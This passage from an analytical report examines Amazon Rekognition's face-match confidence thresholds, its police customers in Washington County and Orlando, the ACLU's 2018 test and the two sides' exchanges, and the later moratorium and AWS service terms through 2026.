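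Washington County was also the only police customer that Amazon acknowledged at the time. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, searched public records and found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition, Washington County and the police department in Orlando, Florida, according to *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* (Pisani and O'Brien, 2020). From December 2017, Orlando tried to use Rekognition to watch live video and send an alert when a wanted person walked past. Such a system depends on its threshold far more than a candidate list does, because the score alone determines whether officers get an alert.

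Orlando's trial could have shown how a threshold works in practice, but it never reached that stage. The city used volunteer officers as test subjects, and some cameras were mounted so high that they filmed only the tops of the officers' heads. In February 2018 an AWS employee reported "positive hits, and some missed faces", according to Biometric Update's *Documents suggest Orlando Police facial recognition pilot training and communication inadequate*. Three months later the police told The Register that they had no data on whether the technology worked. The second phase was no more successful, and the city ended the trial in July 2019. "We've never gotten to the point to test images," its chief information officer told Orlando Weekly.

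Washington County stopped using Rekognition on 10 June 2020, the day Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of the software. In its statement, the sheriff's office defended its policy as responsible but cited the lack of state and federal regulation and concerns about bias in communities of color. It said it could have looked for another supplier but decided not to.

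## Who is responsible for the setting

Washington County's deputies worked without an effective threshold while Amazon was telling the public that police should use 99 percent. Amazon's share of the responsibility depends on what it could have done about the setting and what it did. It could choose the default, recommend a figure for police use, require police by contract to follow it, and check whether they did. Amazon set a default and made a recommendation. There is no sign that it required police to use 99 percent, and it would not say whether it checked.

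| Step | Effect on a police customer | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Applies if the customer sets no threshold | 80 percent in July 2018, and still 80 in September 2026 |
| Recommendation | The customer can ignore it | At least 95 percent on 26 July 2018, then 99 from 27 July |
| Contract term | The customer can lose access for breaking it | No threshold in the terms of May 2026, but rules on disclosure and other practices since early 2020 and a ban on most police use since June 2020 |
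| Check | Amazon learns whether the customer complies | Declined in January 2019 to say whether it tracked thresholds |

### The ACLU's two replies

The ACLU first replied on 26 July 2018, the day it published its test. Amazon had called an 80 percent threshold inappropriate for identifying people. Snow answered that this was Amazon's own default, so Amazon was admitting that a product it marketed to police would "misidentify people by default". The ACLU also knew from running the test that Amazon did not ask users what they wanted Rekognition for and gave them all the same default.

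Snow added that Amazon's website showed an 80 percent score in an example of "Face-Based User Verification", which means checking that people are who they claim to be. He asked why Amazon displayed that score for this purpose if it was too low to identify anyone with reasonable certainty. This point is weaker than the one about the default, because verification usually compares a face with the photos of one person, so a lookalike has far fewer chances to cause an error than in a search of 25,000 faces. But Amazon's statement had not made that distinction either.

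In the second reply, on 27 July, after Wood had raised the recommended figure to 99 percent, Snow said that Amazon was in denial. He said it had gone from a default of 80 percent to 95 and then to 99 within 48 hours without taking responsibility for the product's effect on people. The ACLU of Northern California wanted Amazon to repair any damage already done, name every government agency that had bought the service, stop selling face surveillance to governments, and answer Congress. Of the 28 members falsely matched, Representatives Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis had demanded a meeting with Bezos, and Markey and two others had sent written questions.

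A timeline attached to the reply listed the warnings Amazon had received. In February 2017 the Washington County sheriff's office told Amazon that the ACLU might see their work together as "the government getting in bed with big data". In June 2018 campaigners delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures, and 19 investor groups warned Bezos that the product could hurt the share price.

Amazon had not recommended 80 percent to police, so the sequence from 80 to 95 to 99 is less damning than it sounds. Its advice changed only from 95 to 99. Comparitech's later test found no false matches at 95, so the change may have made little practical difference. But it casts doubt on how settled the advice was, because Wood, as quoted by POGO, wrote that "we continue to recommend" no less than 99 one day after a spokesperson had said 95.

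### Why a higher threshold "could exacerbate" the danger

In the first reply, Snow also argued that Amazon had missed the broader point. He said face recognition could let police track protesters, immigration officers monitor immigrants continuously, and cities watch their own residents. He added that changing the threshold would not remove this danger and "could exacerbate it".

He did not explain how, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If police are recording who attended a protest, correct matches cause the harm. A system that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to them because officers waste less time on the wrong people and have more reason to trust the results.

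Still, raising the threshold does not by itself improve tracking. Every correct match that scores 99 also passes at 80, so a higher threshold cannot identify more protesters and will probably miss some. It could make surveillance worse only indirectly, by making the results reliable enough to act on on a large scale or by making the technology easier to defend politically.

The ACLU's objection to surveillance does not depend on the test, because the ACLU could have demanded the same moratorium if Rekognition had matched nobody. Amazon's answer about thresholds therefore did not address that objection. But the ACLU had chosen to publicise an error count, and Amazon was entitled to dispute what the count showed.

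### Whether the guide already recommended 99 percent

Wood wrote on 27 July that 99 percent was the figure "we recommend in our documentation", according to the CCTV User Group. If Rekognition's developer guide contained this advice before the test, the ACLU had overlooked or ignored it, but if Amazon added it afterwards, the company was criticising the ACLU for not following advice that was not yet in the guide.

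The guide recommended 99 percent by January 2019, six months after the test, when Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quoted from it. Amazon has revised Rekognition's documentation in response to criticism at least once. BuzzFeed News' *We Tested the FBI’s Most Wanted List* reported that Amazon significantly changed its explanation of a different feature, celebrity recognition, after the outlet's reporters contacted it. A later copy of the guide is therefore poor evidence of its wording in July 2018.

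Some evidence casts doubt on Wood's claim. Amazon's spokesperson had given a lower figure the day before, and the company's 2017 blog post for police used a much lower one. In June 2018, Wood defended police use of Rekognition in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition* without mentioning a threshold. According to Gizmodo, an analyst in Clackamas County, next to Washington County, complained in an email that Rekognition's "documentation is very lacking or wrong". None of this rules out a recommendation somewhere in the guide, but it suggests that any such advice was not prominent. A customer who missed it would still have got the default of 80.

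### Amazon's case for leaving the choice to customers

Amazon sells Rekognition for many purposes, and no single threshold suits them all. Wood defended 80 percent as a good default for a broad range of uses but conceded that it was wrong for public safety. Users of a family photo app can tolerate a few wrong matches in return for more correct ones. The right threshold also depends on the quality of the photos, so a customer who knows its own photos is in principle better placed than Amazon to choose. But Washington County's published test used 20 photos, too few to choose a threshold well.

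In his June 2018 post, Wood compared banning face recognition to banning the sale of computers because somebody might use one to do harm. He wrote that organisations that used technology irresponsibly risked legal penalties and public condemnation. He added that AWS's acceptable use policy prohibited uses that were illegal, harmful or a violation of people's rights, and that customers who broke it would lose access.

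That policy targets abuse, but a bad threshold usually causes honest mistakes. A detective who follows the law and picks the wrong man from five faces has probably not broken the policy. Enforcement was also doubtful. Privacy SOS's *Hear no evil, see no evil*, published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, quotes Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice president, speaking at a security conference in July 2018. She said Amazon had not "drawn any red lines" around sales to government and "we often don't know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for".

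Customer confidentiality reasonably explains some of this ignorance. A police force would not want a cloud company looking through its investigations, and Amazon refused to say which other forces used the service. But a threshold is a number attached to a search, and Rekognition has to read it to apply it, so Amazon could presumably count the searches set below 99 percent without anyone seeing a photo. Amazon's concern for confidentiality also has limits, since the current AWS terms allow the company to store the images customers submit to Rekognition and use them to improve the service, unless the customers opt out.

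Amazon relies heavily on complaints instead. In its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, AWS invites anyone who suspects abuse to report it and promises to investigate. But people can only report searches they know about, and Washington County's deputies did not have to mention searches in their arrest reports. Amazon's repeated assurance that it had received no reports of police misuse is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

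### The oven and the pizza

In his best-known argument, Wood compared the threshold to an oven's temperature. He wrote that people should not throw away an oven just because somebody could set it wrong "and burn the pizza". He added that it would be very reasonable for government to specify the confidence level it wanted police to use. AWS still quotes both remarks on its information page about face recognition.

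The pizza comparison is a fair answer to a ban based only on errors at the 80 percent threshold, since a better setting would have removed most or all of them. It explains responsibility less well. A cook can see that a pizza has burnt and usually has to eat it, but a false match can look just like a correct one, and the person it harms is a stranger who had no say in the setting.

Unlike an oven temperature, a score of 99 does not mean the same thing in every product, so a government minimum of "99 percent" could be strict for one company's software and meaningless for another's. Legislators would do better to set a maximum rate of false matches for a given size of gallery and have an independent laboratory work out the threshold for each product. They would also need to limit missed matches, or a police force could comply by using software that rarely found a match.

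### What Amazon told police who ignored its advice

In January 2019 Wood wrote on an AWS blog that the company suspended customers who used its services irresponsibly. A few days later, Gizmodo asked Amazon about Washington County, which used no threshold. A spokesperson answered that police who failed to use 99 percent were not using Rekognition irresponsibly.

This makes the recommendation optional, which is defensible because a lower threshold can help find the right person. But it is hard to reconcile with how Amazon treated its critics. The next month Michael Punke, the AWS policy chief, wrote in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that in each outside test "the service was not used properly". By this standard, the ACLU misused Rekognition by accepting scores of 80, but deputies who accepted any score did not. Amazon could reply that the deputies reviewed their results,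 while the ACLU only counted its matches. But then human review is what makes a search acceptable, and the threshold matters much less than Amazon claimed.

Amazon told Gizmodo that AWS and the sheriff's office had worked together on the system's design and on best practices, including "the proper use of confidence levels" for cold cases. This statement shows that Amazon had discussed the setting with this customer and had an opportunity to object. Amazon did not specify what it had advised or whether it approved of removing the threshold, so the statement does not establish POGO's conclusion that Amazon had privately encouraged police to use lower thresholds. The sheriff's office said that Amazon had supplied documentation and technical support but had not directly trained the investigators.

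### What a safer default would have changed

Raising the default is an obvious remedy for the problem Snow criticized, though neither of the ACLU's replies asked Amazon to do it. A default of 99 percent would have changed the ACLU's result. It would also have applied to Washington County's first web tool, where the search for the hardware store thief might have returned fewer faces or none.

A default of 99 would not have solved the problem for long. It would have produced more of the empty results that puzzled deputies, so the office might have removed the threshold sooner. The county had also thought about the setting, and a default protects customers who never do.

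A developer who copies Amazon's examples also bypasses the default. Five of the six sample programs in *Comparing faces in images*, a section of AWS's guide, set the threshold at 70, and the other sets it at 80. The guide does advise customers to have a person review the result before making a decision that affects someone's rights. Still, it is odd for a company that blamed the ACLU's results on a low threshold to give developers examples with an even lower one.

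Instead of setting a single default for everyone, Amazon could have left the threshold blank and made every customer choose one, or asked customers their purpose, as the ACLU's complaint suggested. The AWS terms already require customers of Amazon Lex, a service for building chatbots, to declare during set-up if their application is aimed at children under 13, so that the company can comply with children's privacy law. A similar set-up question for Rekognition could have triggered a warning or a higher default for police.

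Amazon can also enforce a minimum threshold in the software, and it does so for face searches in streaming video. According to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*, Rekognition raises any threshold below 80 to 80 in those searches. A customer searching with a still photo, as Washington County's deputies did, can set the threshold as low as zero. A stricter rule for live video makes sense because an alert may prompt an officer to act at once, but 80 is still far below the 99 that Amazon recommends for police.

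A mandatory 99 percent threshold for every police search would have been harder to justify because it would have hidden correct matches. For investigators with time to review a list of possible matches, Amazon could instead have required police tools to show each match's score.

### From guidelines to a moratorium

In a February 2019 post, Punke proposed five guidelines that Amazon encouraged legislators to consider. Users of face recognition should obey existing law, including civil rights law. Police should use a threshold of 99 percent, publish regular reports on their use of the technology, and have a person review a match before deciding to interview or detain anyone. Businesses and public bodies that combine face recognition with video surveillance should put up notices.

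The guidelines made the 99 percent figure more prominent, and Punke omitted the developer guide's exception for searches that benefit from more candidates. But he still called the figure "recommended" and wrote that customers were responsible for following the law. He also offered Amazon's help in developing tests for cloud services, which would have given police and legislators better evidence for choosing a threshold.

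About a year later, Amazon moved from advice to contract terms. It told shareholders in 2022 that it had rewritten its legal terms in early 2020 to require certain disclosures and practices from police. In June 2020, it stopped police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that the pause might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Organisations that help trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the service.

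The moratorium went much further than any threshold could and was closer to what the ACLU had asked for in 2018. However, the ACLU wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on more than one company, while Amazon's was voluntary and could end whenever Amazon chose.

### The terms and guidance in 2026

The pause has lasted well beyond its first year. Section 50.9 of the AWS service terms of 11 May 2026 still includes it, with no end date. The pause applies to police departments' use of face comparison in connection with criminal investigations, but exempts searches to identify or locate missing persons.

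Section 50.8 sets rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must train its staff to interpret the results and must publicly describe its use of the technology. It may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency involving a threat of death or serious harm. These rules address several weaknesses in Washington County's practice, and the last one responds to part of the ACLU's concern about tracking. None of them sets a threshold or requires an agency to show its staff the scores.

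The two sections overlap awkwardly, since section 50.8 regulates the kind of search that the moratorium mostly forbids. The terms define a "law enforcement agency" but not a "police department", so the rules in section 50.8 may still matter for agencies outside the moratorium or for criminal cases involving a missing person. They would also apply to police departments if Amazon ended the moratorium.

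These boundaries have already caused disputes. When the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach, because Rekognition has many features that do not compare faces. In a British lawsuit, former Amazon employee Charles Forrest alleged that the company had sold the service to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon denied letting police use face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* (June 2024). Without a public customer list or an outside audit, the public can do little to check either side's account.

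For other customers, Amazon has changed its examples more than its defaults. In its AWS service card, it suggests a score of 95 for identity checks and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. On its public information page, it still recommends 99 for public safety and also uses 99 in an example about employee badges. The figures for identity checks and employee badges are both well above the 80 that Snow criticised on Amazon's website in 2018.

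AWS has not changed the default threshold. A police force may still use Rekognition to look for a missing person, and if it does not set a threshold, its search will run at the same default the ACLU used.
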